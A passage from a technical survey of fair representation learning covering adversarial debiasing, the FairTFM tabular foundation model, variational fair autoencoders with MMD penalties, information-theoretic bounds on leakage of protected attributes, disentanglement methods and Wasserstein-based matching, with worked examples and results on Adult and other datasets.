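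Zhang and colleagues prove that if training converges, it leads to a fair model, under certain assumptions about the shape of the adversary's loss. They say that neural networks mostly do not satisfy these assumptions. In practice, one has to experiment. Fairlearn, an open-source software library, includes this method, and its documentation page *Adversarial Mitigation* recommends raising the weight on the adversary gradually while lowering the step size faster, so that their product goes to zero. It adds that networks with a single hidden layer were easier to train than deeper ones on some tabular datasets.

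### Accuracy and fairness on Adult

Without an adversary, the network of Beutel and colleagues predicted income on the Adult dataset with 82.3 percent accuracy. Its demographic parity gap was 19.1 points. Its false positive rates differed by 10.8 points between men and women, and its true positive rates by 5.9 points. An adversary therefore has more to correct under demographic parity than under equalized odds.

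Zhang and colleagues report equalized odds to within 1 percent on Adult, with little loss of accuracy. Their false positive and false negative rates differed less between the sexes than those of Beutel and colleagues, though the earlier method missed fewer high earners overall. The prediction-only method's strong result is unsurprising because it optimizes exactly the quantity that the test measures.

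In a harder test, Madras and colleagues trained the encoder, froze it, and then trained a new classifier on Z with no fairness term, as a buyer indifferent to fairness would. They tried three versions of the adversary's loss, for demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity (which requires only one of the two error rates to match), and measured all three gaps for each version. When the gap on a criterion was small, the version trained for that criterion was the most accurate. An encoder trained for equalized odds, for instance, lost more accuracy in reaching a small parity gap than one trained for parity. At larger gaps the ranking was uneven, which Madras and colleagues attribute to the instability of adversarial training. For demographic parity they also tried the log-loss of Edwards and Storkey, which gave lower accuracy than their own loss at small gaps.

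Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern. The method of Edwards and Storkey, which targets demographic parity, reduced the parity gap the most on Adult. LAFTR and both versions of Zhao and colleagues' own method reached small equalized odds gaps and also reduced the parity gap. The numbers are not directly comparable between papers, because the equalized odds gap in the LAFTR paper is the sum of the differences in the two error rates, while Zhao and colleagues report the larger difference.

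An owner therefore has to choose a criterion before training. All the versions remove information about sex that is unrelated to income. They differ in how they treat information about sex that is related to income, and most of the potential loss in accuracy depends on that difference.

### Gradient reversal in a pretrained model for tables

All of these methods train a new encoder for every dataset, whereas a tabular foundation model is one large network trained in advance on many tables. A user gives it a new table in which some rows have labels, and it predicts the missing labels without changing its weights, so the user cannot add a fairness term to the training loss. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) moves the adversary into this initial training, producing a model called FairTFM. A bank using FairTFM, for example, marks the column for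 sex as protected, and the model adapts its representation accordingly.

The network was trained on 300,000 artificial tables, each with six features and 150 rows. In every table, one feature was picked at random, removed from the inputs and treated as the protected attribute. The network has one output for the label and another, the adversary, for the protected attribute, with a gradient reversal layer in front of the second. Because the protected attribute changes from table to table, a separately trained adversary would have to be retrained for each one. With gradient reversal, a single adversary works for all the tables, because the labelled rows indicate which attribute it should predict. In the rows without labels, a placeholder replaces the protected attribute, so a bank using the network, for example, would not need to know a new applicant's sex.

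Kenfack and colleagues tested the model on 132 tasks. Of these, 120 come from the American Community Survey, which is run by the US Census Bureau, with one task for each combination of five outcomes (such as income and employment), three protected attributes (sex, age and race) and eight states. The table shows averages over these 120 tasks. TabPFNv2.5 is one of the strongest ordinary tabular foundation models, and XGBoost is a popular method that combines many decision trees. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the two differences in error rates.

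| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 | 0.770 | 0.801 | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| XGBoost | 0.744 | 0.760 | 0.116 | 0.144 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.754 | 0.077 | 0.098 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 0.711 | 0.743 | 0.063 | 0.076 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 0.688 | 0.731 | 0.059 | 0.072 |

FairTFM's fairness gaps are 32 to 75 percent smaller than TabPFNv2.5's, depending on λ and the criterion, and its accuracy is 5 to 11 percent lower. Its accuracy is at least 2 percent lower than XGBoost's. Part of the accuracy loss relative to TabPFNv2.5 is unrelated to fairness, because FairTFM is a much simpler network. Kenfack and colleagues also trained the same small network without the adversary. On ten of the tasks, it was about as accurate as FairTFM with λ = 0.7, but less fair.

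The figures for λ = 25 are harder to interpret because a large λ may push many scores to the same side of the cut-off, and a model that gives everyone the same answer has no gaps. The AUC of 0.731 shows that the scores still rank people fairly well, but some of the reduction in the gaps could come from more people receiving the same answer.

The other 12 tasks come from six well-known datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. With λ = 0.7, FairTFM had an average parity gap of 4.9 points and an accuracy of 75.2 percent, compared with 9.7 points and 79.3 percent for TabPFNv2.5. An older approach, which retrains XGBoost for each task under an explicit fairness constraint, had a parity gap of 6.2 points and an accuracy of 77.7 percent. Although FairTFM was less accurate, it ranked people better, with an AUC of 0.803 compared with about 0.70. In a separate comparison on income data from Alabama, the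 constrained models had the better trade-off for equalized odds when age was the protected attribute. FairTFM's main advantage is that it needs no retraining.

Kenfack and colleagues also used the Alabama data to check whether the representation contains less of the protected attribute. Averaged over sex, race and age, a probe predicted the attribute with an AUC of 0.783 from the original inputs, 0.746 from the representation of the small network without an adversary, and 0.542 from that of FairTFM with λ = 25. If the probe's scores had bell-shaped distributions of equal width in the two groups, the last two AUCs would correspond to adversary scores of about 0.36 and 0.06, so a user with this probe could produce a parity gap of 36 points from the network without an adversary and 6 points from FairTFM. Information about income survived much better, with an AUC of 0.805 for λ = 0.7, compared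 with 0.823 without the adversary. The paper describes the probe as linear in one place and as XGBoost in another. If it was XGBoost, the drop to 0.542 is fairly strong evidence of removal. A linear probe could have missed much of the remaining information, as the example with the two yes/no entries shows.

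## Variational autoencoders that separate the attribute from the representation

If an adversary fails to predict A from Z, a better one might still succeed. Variational autoencoders instead add noise to Z, which limits how much it can hold about anyone, and give A directly to the decoder, the part of the network that rebuilds the record. Storing A in Z then uses up limited capacity without improving the rebuilt record.

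### How a variational autoencoder works

An ordinary autoencoder compresses a record x into a short list of numbers z, from which a decoder rebuilds the record. In the variational version, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, the encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each coordinate of z, and then draws the coordinate at random:

$$z=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,1).$$

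The same person therefore gets a slightly different z each time, and q(z|x) is the distribution of these draws. The decoder gives a probability p(x|z) for every possible record. If all the columns are yes/no answers, it does this by outputting one probability per column. The model also needs a prior p(z), which is the same for everyone and is usually a standard normal for each coordinate.

Training should make the actual records probable under the model. The probability of a record is the average of p(x|z) over all the z that the prior could produce, which is too expensive to compute. But there is a lower bound that needs only the z that the encoder draws. To get it, multiply and divide by q(z|x), and use the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

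$$\log p(x)=\log \mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\!\left[\frac{p(x|z)\,p(z)}{q(z|x)}\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

Training maximizes the right-hand side. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds records well. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log q(z|x) − log p(z), which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For one coordinate it equals

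$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right).$$

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for everyone adds nothing to the KL penalty, but it is pure noise. A precise coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds about 3.8 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and a bit is 0.69 nats.) Averaged over everyone, the penalty is at least I(Z;X), the information that Z contains about the record.

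Training keeps information in a coordinate of Z only if this improves the reconstruction term by more than it increases the KL penalty. Otherwise the coordinate becomes noise. If every coordinate becomes noise, Z has collapsed. It then passes every fairness test but is useless for classification, because it contains no information about the input.

### Giving the decoder the attribute

Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, give A to both the encoder and the decoder. The lower bound becomes

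$$\log p(x|a)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{q(z|x,a)}[\log p(x|z,a)]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z|x,a)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

Suppose one coordinate of Z marks a person's sex, with mean +1 for men, −1 for women, and σ = 1. By the formula above, it adds a KL penalty of half a nat per person. In an ordinary variational autoencoder, the coordinate may still lower the total loss, because sex helps the decoder choose between "husband" and "wife" in the family column of Adult. If the decoder already receives A, the coordinate doesn't improve reconstruction, and setting its mean to zero for everyone removes the penalty.

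This version never uses Y, and Louizos and colleagues warn that the result may be useless for predicting Y if A and Y are correlated. They therefore add a second layer. In the extended model, the outcome y and a further hidden variable u produce z, and then z and a produce the record. The variable u stands for everything in z that the outcome does not explain. For a person whose outcome is on record, the lower bound is

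$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\bigl[\log p(x|z,a)+\log p(z|u,y)-\log q(z|x,a)-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(u|z,y)\,\|\,p(u)\bigr)\bigr].$$

At the same time, a classifier q(y|z), here a logistic regression, learns to predict the outcome from z. Training can also use records with no outcome by averaging over the possible outcomes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities.

The second layer reopens a leak. Z now depends on income, and high earners are more common among the men in Adult. If high earners' representations lie in one region, a larger share of the men will be there. Louizos and colleagues remove this difference with a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two groups' representations. The full objective, which training maximizes, is

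$$\sum_{\text{people}}\bigl(\mathcal L+\alpha\,\mathbb E[\log q(y|z)]\bigr)-\beta\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(Z_{A=0},Z_{A=1}).$$

The parameter α weights outcome prediction, and β weights matching between the groups. The penalty compares all men with all women, regardless of income, so the method aims for demographic parity.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Whereas the prototype method matches only the groups' averages, MMD compares the averages of many functions of Z at once. In practice one computes it from a kernel, a measure of how similar two representations are, such as the Gaussian kernel

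$$k(z,z')=e^{-\gamma (z-z')^2}.$$

MMD² is the average similarity of two men, plus the average similarity of two women, minus twice the average similarity of a man and a woman. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

For example, let Z be a single number that is −1 or +1 for men and −2 or +2 for women, with equal frequency. Both means are zero, so a comparison of means finds no difference. The variances are 1 and 4. Take γ = ½. Two randomly chosen men have either the same number (similarity 1) or numbers 2 apart (similarity 0.135), which averages 0.568. For two women the average is 0.500. A man and a woman are either 1 or 3 apart, with similarities of 0.607 and 0.011 and an average of 0.309. Therefore

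$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=0.568+0.500-2\times0.309=0.45.$$

The result depends heavily on γ. At γ = 0.01, the kernel is so wide that everyone looks similar, and MMD² falls to 0.002, even though Z reveals everyone's sex. If the kernel is too narrow, nobody resembles anyone else, and even two random samples of men look different. So a low MMD is reassuring only if the kernel's width suits the data. (The next section sets MMD beside the Sinkhorn divergence, which has a similar setting.)

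Comparing all pairs in a batch is slow, so Louizos and colleagues approximate the result by computing 500 cosines of random combinations of the coordinates and comparing their averages between the groups.

### Results on Adult, German and Health

Louizos and colleagues tested the method on the three datasets that Zemel and colleagues had used. The Louizos paper gives age as the protected attribute for Adult, but its plot of the Adult representations shows men and women, so "age" is probably a mistake.

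On Adult, the prototypes had the highest accuracy and the smallest gap in predictions between the groups. But a random forest, a nonlinear probe, could still detect the protected attribute in them, and the variational fair autoencoder removed more of it. The MMD penalty also reduced the gap considerably. On the German credit data, no probe did better than chance with any method, though the prototypes' predictions still differed between the groups. The Health data are little help in judging usefulness, because only 15 percent of the patients went to hospital and every classifier predicted that nobody would. Without the penalty, even a linear probe could detect the protected attribute on the Health data, but with it only the random forest did better than chance.

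Removing an attribute can even improve accuracy if the attribute is unrelated to the outcome. In photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, the method cut a probe's accuracy at predicting the lighting direction from about 96 percent to about 50 percent. Accuracy at recognizing the person rose from 78 to 85 percent.

Louizos and colleagues show their fairness results only as charts. In *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder*, Botros and Tomczak (2018) repeated the experiment on Adult with the same network sizes and reported numerical results. They measured the gap as the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities.

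| Model | Accuracy for income | Accuracy of a linear probe for sex | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the majority | 75.0% | 67.0% | – |
| Fair autoencoder without MMD | 82.0% | 66.1% | 5.4 points |
| Fair autoencoder with MMD | 81.3% | 67.4% | 2.5 points |
| Botros and Tomczak's version with MMD | 82.2% | 67.2% | 3.3 points |

The penalty halved the gap and reduced accuracy by less than one point. Botros and Tomczak's own version addresses a partial form of collapse, in which the second layer becomes inactive. They connect that layer directly to the record and replace its standard normal prior with a more flexible one. Their version predicted income slightly better but had a slightly larger gap.

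They also tried a harder case in which the owner knows the sex of only 5 percent of the people. The gap was 11.4 points without a penalty and 8.1 with MMD, which can compare only the few people whose sex is known. It was 5.6 points with a penalty on I(Z;A|X), the information about sex that Z contains beyond what can be inferred from the record. The last result is surprisingly good, because that penalty is zero for any encoder that does not receive A, however many proxies it uses.

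*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) still uses the basic approach. It includes a "Fair VAE" that combines a weighted variational autoencoder with an MMD penalty and compresses each record to a single number.

### A bound that needs no adversary

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, derive an upper bound on I(Z;A) from the two terms that a variational autoencoder already has. They start by splitting the information that Z holds about X and A together in two ways:

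$$I(Z;X)+I(Z;A|X)=I(Z;A)+I(Z;X|A).$$

Their encoder receives only X. For a person whose record is known, Z then depends only on random noise, so A says nothing more about it, and I(Z;A|X) = 0. This leaves

$$I(Z;A)=I(Z;X)-I(Z;X|A).$$

The last term equals H(X|A) − H(X|Z,A), where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about a record when only A is known, and H(X|Z,A) is what remains when Z is known as well. No decoder can have an average log-loss below H(X|Z,A). Putting the decoder's loss in its place gives

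$$I(Z;A)\ \le\ \underbrace{I(Z;X)}_{\text{compression}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[-\log p(x|z,a)]}_{\text{reconstruction given }A}-H(X|A).$$

A small example shows how the terms work together. Suppose a record consists of two independent random bits, a perfect proxy for A and an unrelated bit B. Then H(X|A) is 1 bit. With a perfect decoder, the four simplest representations give these values:

| Z contains | Compression term | Reconstruction term | Bound | True I(Z;A) |
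|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy and B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the proxy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the proxy from Z improves the compression and does not hurt the reconstruction, because the decoder receives A separately. Dropping B as well leaves the bound at zero, so the bound alone does not prevent collapse. Moyer and colleagues combine it, with weight λ, with the ordinary objective of an autoencoder whose decoder receives A, and maximize

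$$\mathbb E\bigl[(1+\lambda)\log p(x|z,a)-\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\|p(z))-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\|q(z))\bigr],$$

where q(z) is the distribution of Z over the whole population. The average of the last divergence is I(Z;X). Since q(z) is hard to compute, they estimate this term by comparing the encoder's distributions for all pairs of people in a batch. A second version adds a classifier that predicts Y from Z.

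They give two reasons for not using an adversary. An adversary's loss yields only a lower bound on I(Z;A), as described in the previous section, and training against an adversary means solving a second optimization problem inside the first, whereas their objective is a single function. They accept that an optimal adversary would do equally well.

On Adult, they trained new probes with up to three hidden layers on each method's representations. The strongest probe predicted sex with 77.6 percent accuracy from their own method's representations, compared with 88.2 percent from the variational fair autoencoder's and 88.8 percent from those of an adversarial method by Qizhe Xie and colleagues. Always guessing "man" would have been right 67.5 percent of the time. Accuracy for income was 84.2 percent with both their method and the variational fair autoencoder, and 83.1 percent with the adversarial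 method. The adversary used to train the adversarial method predicted sex badly, but a new one predicted it easily. On the much smaller German dataset, there was no clear difference between the methods.

The gap between the 88.2 percent and Botros and Tomczak's 67.4 percent for the same kind of model probably comes from the probes. Botros and Tomczak used logistic regression, which also let Moyer and colleagues reproduce the good results that Louizos and colleagues had reported. The MMD penalty had apparently hidden sex from linear probes without removing it. Moyer and colleagues' method did better, but a probe still beat the majority guess by 10 points, so the representation kept a good deal of information about sex.

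The bound has two weaknesses. First, a poor decoder makes it loose. If the decoder in the example lost 0.3 bits more than necessary, the bound for "only B" would be 0.3 bits instead of zero. Second, H(X|A) is unknown for real data. Training can ignore this term because it is constant, but without it an owner cannot compute the bound, and so cannot use it to promise that Z holds less than some amount of information about A.

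*Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) still uses an adversary. It argues that the best possible autoencoder of this kind already makes Z independent of A, so a further penalty does no harm in principle. The adversary pushes actual training towards that optimum.

### Setting a limit in advance

An owner who uses any of these methods has to try many weights before finding one that gives an acceptable result. Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, let the owner state the limit ε directly:

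$$\text{maximize } I(X;Z|A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(Z;A)<\epsilon.$$

The method maximizes the information Z gives about the record beyond what A already gives, and estimates this from the reconstruction. It also limits I(Z;A), and can check that limit in two ways. C₁ is the average divergence between the encoder's output and the prior, which is always at least I(Z;A) and contains no unknown constant. C₂ is an adversary's estimate of I(Z;A), which is closer to the true value but can be too low.

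The weights on the two limits adjust themselves during training. After each step,

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_i+\eta\,(C_i-\epsilon_i)\bigr),$$

so a weight grows as long as Z violates its limit and shrinks afterwards. For four different limits, a single run of this method gave representations with more information about X than the best of 25 runs with fixed weights. On the Health data it handled 18 groups, defined by age and sex. Song and colleagues write that the variational fair autoencoder cannot do this, although Louizos and colleagues do describe a version of MMD that compares each group with the whole population.

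C₁ is a safe but very loose upper bound on I(Z;A), because it counts all the information in Z. In the two-bit example, it is at least 1 bit even for the harmless representation that contains only B. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments on Adult, C₁ was 9.95, while their estimate of I(Z;A) was 0.08. Information about sex cannot exceed 0.69 nats, so a bound of 9.95 rules nothing out. Limiting C₁ enough to matter would also remove nearly all the useful information. In practice, the method therefore relies on C₂, which depends on an adversary.

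Song and colleagues also show that most earlier methods are special cases of their scheme, with weights fixed by hand. The variational fair autoencoder gives C₁ a weight of 1, and they point out that an objective with this weight does not favour a Z that is informative about X. Collapse can therefore happen even when training works as intended.

*Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) studies a similar problem in theory. It limits both I(Z;A) and the total information in Z, and shows that allowing a little leakage can make Z more useful for the task.

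### What a limit on information guarantees

How small does I(Z;A) have to be? Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, prove that it limits the demographic parity gap Δ of every classifier that uses only Z. A somewhat sharper version of their result follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard link between divergences and differences in probability. If π is the share of one group in the population, then in nats

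$$I(Z;A)\ \ge\ 2\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta^2.$$

Two thirds of the people in Adult are men, which gives Δ ≤ 1.5 √I(Z;A). The limit of 0.1 nats that Song and colleagues used therefore allows a gap of up to 47 points. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points requires keeping I(Z;A) below 0.0044 nats. Ordinary classifiers usually have much smaller gaps than these bounds allow, but an owner needs to know the worst case before releasing Z to strangers.

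Gupta and colleagues start from the same identity as Moyer and colleagues, I(Z;A) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|A), but they estimate the last term without a decoder. A decoder has to model every detail of the record, relevant or not, and a bad one makes the bound loose. Instead, they set a matching task. Take a woman's record x, her representation z, and a set of M representations $z_1,\dots,z_M$ of women that includes hers. A learned function f scores how well each representation fits the record, and

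$$I(Z;X|A)\ \ge\ \mathbb E\left[\log\frac{e^{f(z,x,a)}}{\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{f(z_j,x,a)}}\right].$$

All the candidates are women, so information about sex in Z does not help find the right one, and only other information raises the score.

They also change the term for predicting the outcome, so that it no longer rewards Z for encoding the information about sex that income carries. They maximize I(Y;Z|A), in practice by giving the training classifier A along with Z. Z then has to supply only the information about income that sex does not provide. This can fail in unusual cases. If the outcome is positive exactly when a bit in the record differs from A, then Z and A together predict it perfectly, but a later user who has only Z cannot predict it.

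They compared six methods, training each at many settings. They then trained a new classifier with one hidden layer on the representations and plotted the classifier's accuracy against its largest parity gap in five runs. The table gives the area over this curve, where 1 is the best possible.

| Method | Adult | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.307 | 0.319 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.251 | 0.202 |
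| Moyer and colleagues | 0.182 | 0.191 |
| LAFTR | 0.155 | – |

LAFTR has no result for Health because it needs exactly two groups, and the protected attribute there was age, divided into nine bands. Two other adversarial methods scored lower than LAFTR on Adult. Song and colleagues' method was competitive at small gaps but could not reach high accuracy when larger gaps were acceptable. Gupta and colleagues attribute this limitation to the looseness of C₁.

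The contrastive estimate can never exceed log M, which is about 4.9 nats with 128 candidates. Song and colleagues' representation of Adult held about 9.9 nats of information about the record beyond A, and for a representation with that much information, the resulting bound on I(Z;A) would be at least 5 nats too high. Gupta and colleagues got better results by counting the contrastive term twice, which means minimizing I(Z;X) − 2I(Z;X|A). This works well as a training objective, but the quantity is smaller than I(Z;A), so a low value no longer proves that Z is fair. The theorem still holds, but the owner needs another way to measure I(Z;A) before relying on it.

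### Several attributes in separate coordinates

All these methods require the owner to choose the protected attribute before training. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, postpone the choice. Their encoder gives each attribute $a_j$, such as sex or age group, its own coordinate $b_j$ and puts everything else into z. A user who needs predictions that are fair with respect to sex deletes the coordinate for sex. One who is concerned about older women deletes the coordinates for both sex and age. The encoder needs the attributes only during training, which maximizes

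$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\log p(x|z,b)+\alpha\sum_j\log p(a_j|b_j)\Bigr]-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Bigl(q(z,b)\,\Big\|\,q(z)\prod_j q(b_j)\Bigr)-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z,b|x)\,\|\,p(z,b)\bigr).$$

The first and last terms are those of an ordinary variational autoencoder. The α term makes each $b_j$ predict its attribute, and the γ term makes the coordinates $b_j$ independent of one another and of z. To estimate the γ term, Creager and colleagues train an adversary to distinguish real representations from artificial ones that combine coordinates from different people. If the adversary cannot tell them apart, the coordinates are independent, so this method too depends on the quality of an adversary.

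The method worked best on artificial images of simple shapes, in which the shape was correlated with its horizontal position. The task was to predict the position without a gap between shapes. Deleting the coordinate for shape removed almost all of the gap and barely reduced accuracy, while autoencoders without the α term reduced the gap by at most about 5 points.

Results on real data were mixed. On statistics for 1,994 US neighbourhoods, with three protected attributes including the share of Black residents, the method was generally more accurate than its competitors, though not for every combination of attributes. On CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs, the task was to predict heavy make-up, with sex, eyeglasses and chubbiness as the protected attributes. For some combinations, the method found no solution with a small gap. The adversary did not work well on data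 of this size, so Creager and colleagues replaced it with a direct but biased estimate.

They also noticed that classifiers trained on the encoder's means, without the noise, were more accurate but had much larger gaps. An owner should therefore release noisy draws of Z and keep the means private. The "Fair VAE" in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* uses the means. A later section compares noisy and deterministic encoders under strong probes.

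The method has trouble with correlated attributes because its terms then conflict. If older people in the data are more often women, a coordinate that predicts age well and one that predicts sex well cannot be independent. The same conflict arises when A and Y are correlated. If income differs between the sexes, a z that is independent of sex cannot contain all the information about income.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAD-VAE*, respond by adding a code for the information that A and Y share. In photographs of faces, this code might represent a moustache if it is related both to sex and to how attractive people find the face. The remaining codes for A and Y can then be independent without losing information. When predicting smiles on CelebA, with sex as the protected attribute, CAD-VAE had an accuracy of 92.3 percent and an equalized odds gap of 2.1 points, compared with 89.2 percent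 and 7.6 points for Creager and colleagues' method. Its demographic parity gap was larger, at 11.2 points against 7.2, as expected, because the predictor uses the shared code, which contains information about sex. The method therefore suits an owner who wants equalized odds better than one who wants demographic parity. Ma and colleagues keep the other codes separate by minimizing a lower bound on the information those codes share, so the objection to adversaries applies here too.

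Work from 2026 continues to divide Z into parts. *TEMPER* (2026) applies a variational autoencoder to the representations that face recognition systems store. It gives the attribute a separate code, with a prior mean learned for each group. The decoder rebuilds the original representation from this code and the part meant for recognition. *FairNVT* (2026), which is not variational, adds noise to the sensitive part instead of deleting it, and notes that exact independence is hard to achieve in practice.

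*FairSplit* (2026) divides a representation into a fair part and a sensitive part and tests the division. On features from CLIP, a widely used image model, a linear probe predicted the protected attribute from the fair part with a balanced accuracy of 50 to 64 percent, where guessing gives 50 percent. A nonlinear probe recovered the attribute from the fair part in every setting.

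## Matching the groups with optimal transport

Adversaries and limits on mutual information address how well group membership can be predicted from Z, whereas optimal transport measures how far, on average, the representations would have to move for both groups to have the same distribution. Some methods penalize this distance while training an encoder. Others leave the model unchanged and move its scores to a distribution that all groups share.

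### The Wasserstein distance

Suppose an income model gives three women scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three men scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. To turn the women's distribution into the men's, we have to decide which woman's score moves to which man's. Such a pairing is a transport plan, and its cost is the average distance moved. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\lVert z-z'\rVert .$$

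P and Q are the two groups' distributions. A plan π is a joint distribution of pairs (z, z′) in which z follows P and z′ follows Q. If the groups differ in size, a plan can split one person's probability among several members of the other group.

For single numbers there is no need to search, because pairing people by rank is always a cheapest plan. If $F_P^{-1}(t)$ is the score below which a share t of the group lies, then

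$$W_1(P,Q)=\int_0^1\bigl|F_P^{-1}(t)-F_Q^{-1}(t)\bigr|\,dt .$$

| Rank within group | Woman | Man | Distance | Barycentre (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Highest | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The distance is 0.2. Leaving the scores of 0.4 and 0.6 where they are and moving one woman from 0.2 to 0.8 gives the same average distance. A second version of the distance, W₂, is the square root of the average squared distance, so one long move increases it more than several short moves with the same total. Pairing by rank gives an average squared distance of 0.04, and the single long move gives 0.12.

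The barycentre is the distribution with the smallest weighted total transport cost from the groups' distributions. When scores are single numbers and the cost is squared distance, it is the weighted average of the groups' scores at each rank. Equal weights give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If women were a third of the population, the barycentre would be closer to the men's scores, at about 0.33, 0.53 and 0.73.

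### Groups that do not overlap

Suppose every woman has Z = 0 and every man has Z = d. Any d other than zero identifies everyone's sex, so I(Z;A) is one bit whether d is 0.01 or 10. An encoder that brings the groups a little closer together gets no credit for it. MMD does fall, but with the Gaussian kernel from the previous section (γ = ½) it equals

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=2-2e^{-d^2/2},$$

and at d = 5 its slope is only 0.00004. The Wasserstein distance is d itself, with a slope of 1 at any distance, so the encoder always gets a signal to move the groups together.

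Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* that training samples from two groups typically have no values in common, even if the underlying distributions overlap. The Wasserstein distance between the samples is still well defined. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, compares it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can be infinite in this situation.

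The gradient is easy to compute once the optimal plan is known. In the example with three women and three men, it pushes each woman's score up towards her partner's and each man's score down towards his partner's, with equal strength. A small change in the scores might also change the pairs, but Jiang and colleagues show that one can ignore this and differentiate the distances within the current pairs.

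### A critic with a bounded slope

A representation usually has many coordinates, and then people have no natural rank. Searching over all plans is slow for large groups. Most methods that penalize the distance on Z therefore use an equivalent formula, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\max_{D}\ \bigl(\mathbb E_{z\sim Q}[D(z)]-\mathbb E_{z\sim P}[D(z)]\bigr),$$

where the maximum is over all functions D whose slope is at most 1, so that $|D(z)-D(z')|\le\lVert z-z'\rVert$. It is easy to see why no such function can exceed the distance. Take any transport plan. Within each pair, D differs by no more than the distance between the two people, so the averages of D differ by no more than the cost of the plan. In the example, the function D(z) = z has an average of 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. The difference is 0.2, which equals the cost of pairing by rank, so both the function and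 the plan must be optimal.

D can be a neural network, which is then called a critic. Like an adversary, the critic trains alternately with the encoder, but it outputs an unbounded number instead of a probability, so it does not saturate when the groups are far apart. Its slope must be limited, because otherwise training could increase the difference indefinitely by scaling up the critic's output.

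The simplest way to limit the slope is to clip every weight of the critic to a small range [−c, c] after each update. This keeps the slope below some constant K, which is usually unknown, so the critic estimates K times the distance. A common alternative is to add a penalty on the critic's gradient.

Feng and colleagues' method, which the first section compared with the prototypes on reconstruction error, uses clipping. They train the critic until its estimate changes by less than 0.001 and then update the autoencoder to lower both the reconstruction error and the estimated distance. In the main experiments, the encoder, decoder and critic are all linear.

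A linear critic can't see much. It computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of Z, so the difference between its averages depends only on the groups' means. If each weight lies between −c and c, the largest difference it can find is

$$c\sum_j\bigl|\text{mean of }Z_j\text{ for men}-\text{mean of }Z_j\text{ for women}\bigr| .$$

Apart from the constant, this is the fairness term of the prototype method, and it misses the same differences. If the Wasserstein distance were exactly zero, no classifier could predict the protected attribute better than random guessing. Feng and colleagues write that their approach automatically ensures this, but a linear critic cannot establish that the distance is zero.

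The experiments used linear classifiers, for which matching the groups' means does much to equalize their average predicted scores. With race as the protected attribute on the Adult dataset, average scores in the five racial categories ranged from 0.153 to 0.261 with the original data, and from 0.237 to 0.240 with the learned representation. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.64 to 0.42, a larger drop than when sex was the protected attribute.

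They also tested whether the representation can undo artificial discrimination. They paired men with the most similar women, chose 1,399 pairs in which both were high earners, and changed the woman's label to low earner. A linear classifier trained on the falsified labels marked 84.4 percent of these women as high earners when it used the representation, but only 40.6 percent when it used the original data. On the German credit data, with 93 pairs, the figures were 46.2 and 8.6 percent. The test suits the method because every mislabeled woman has a close male counterpart.

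### The Sinkhorn divergence

Another way to handle many coordinates is to compute a slightly blurred transport plan directly, without a critic. The method adds a penalty on plans that commit each person to a single partner:

$$\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\min_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\lVert z-z'\rVert^2+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P\otimes Q).$$

The plan P⊗Q pairs people at random. The larger ε is, the closer the best plan comes to random pairing. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the best plan quickly by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table of pairs.

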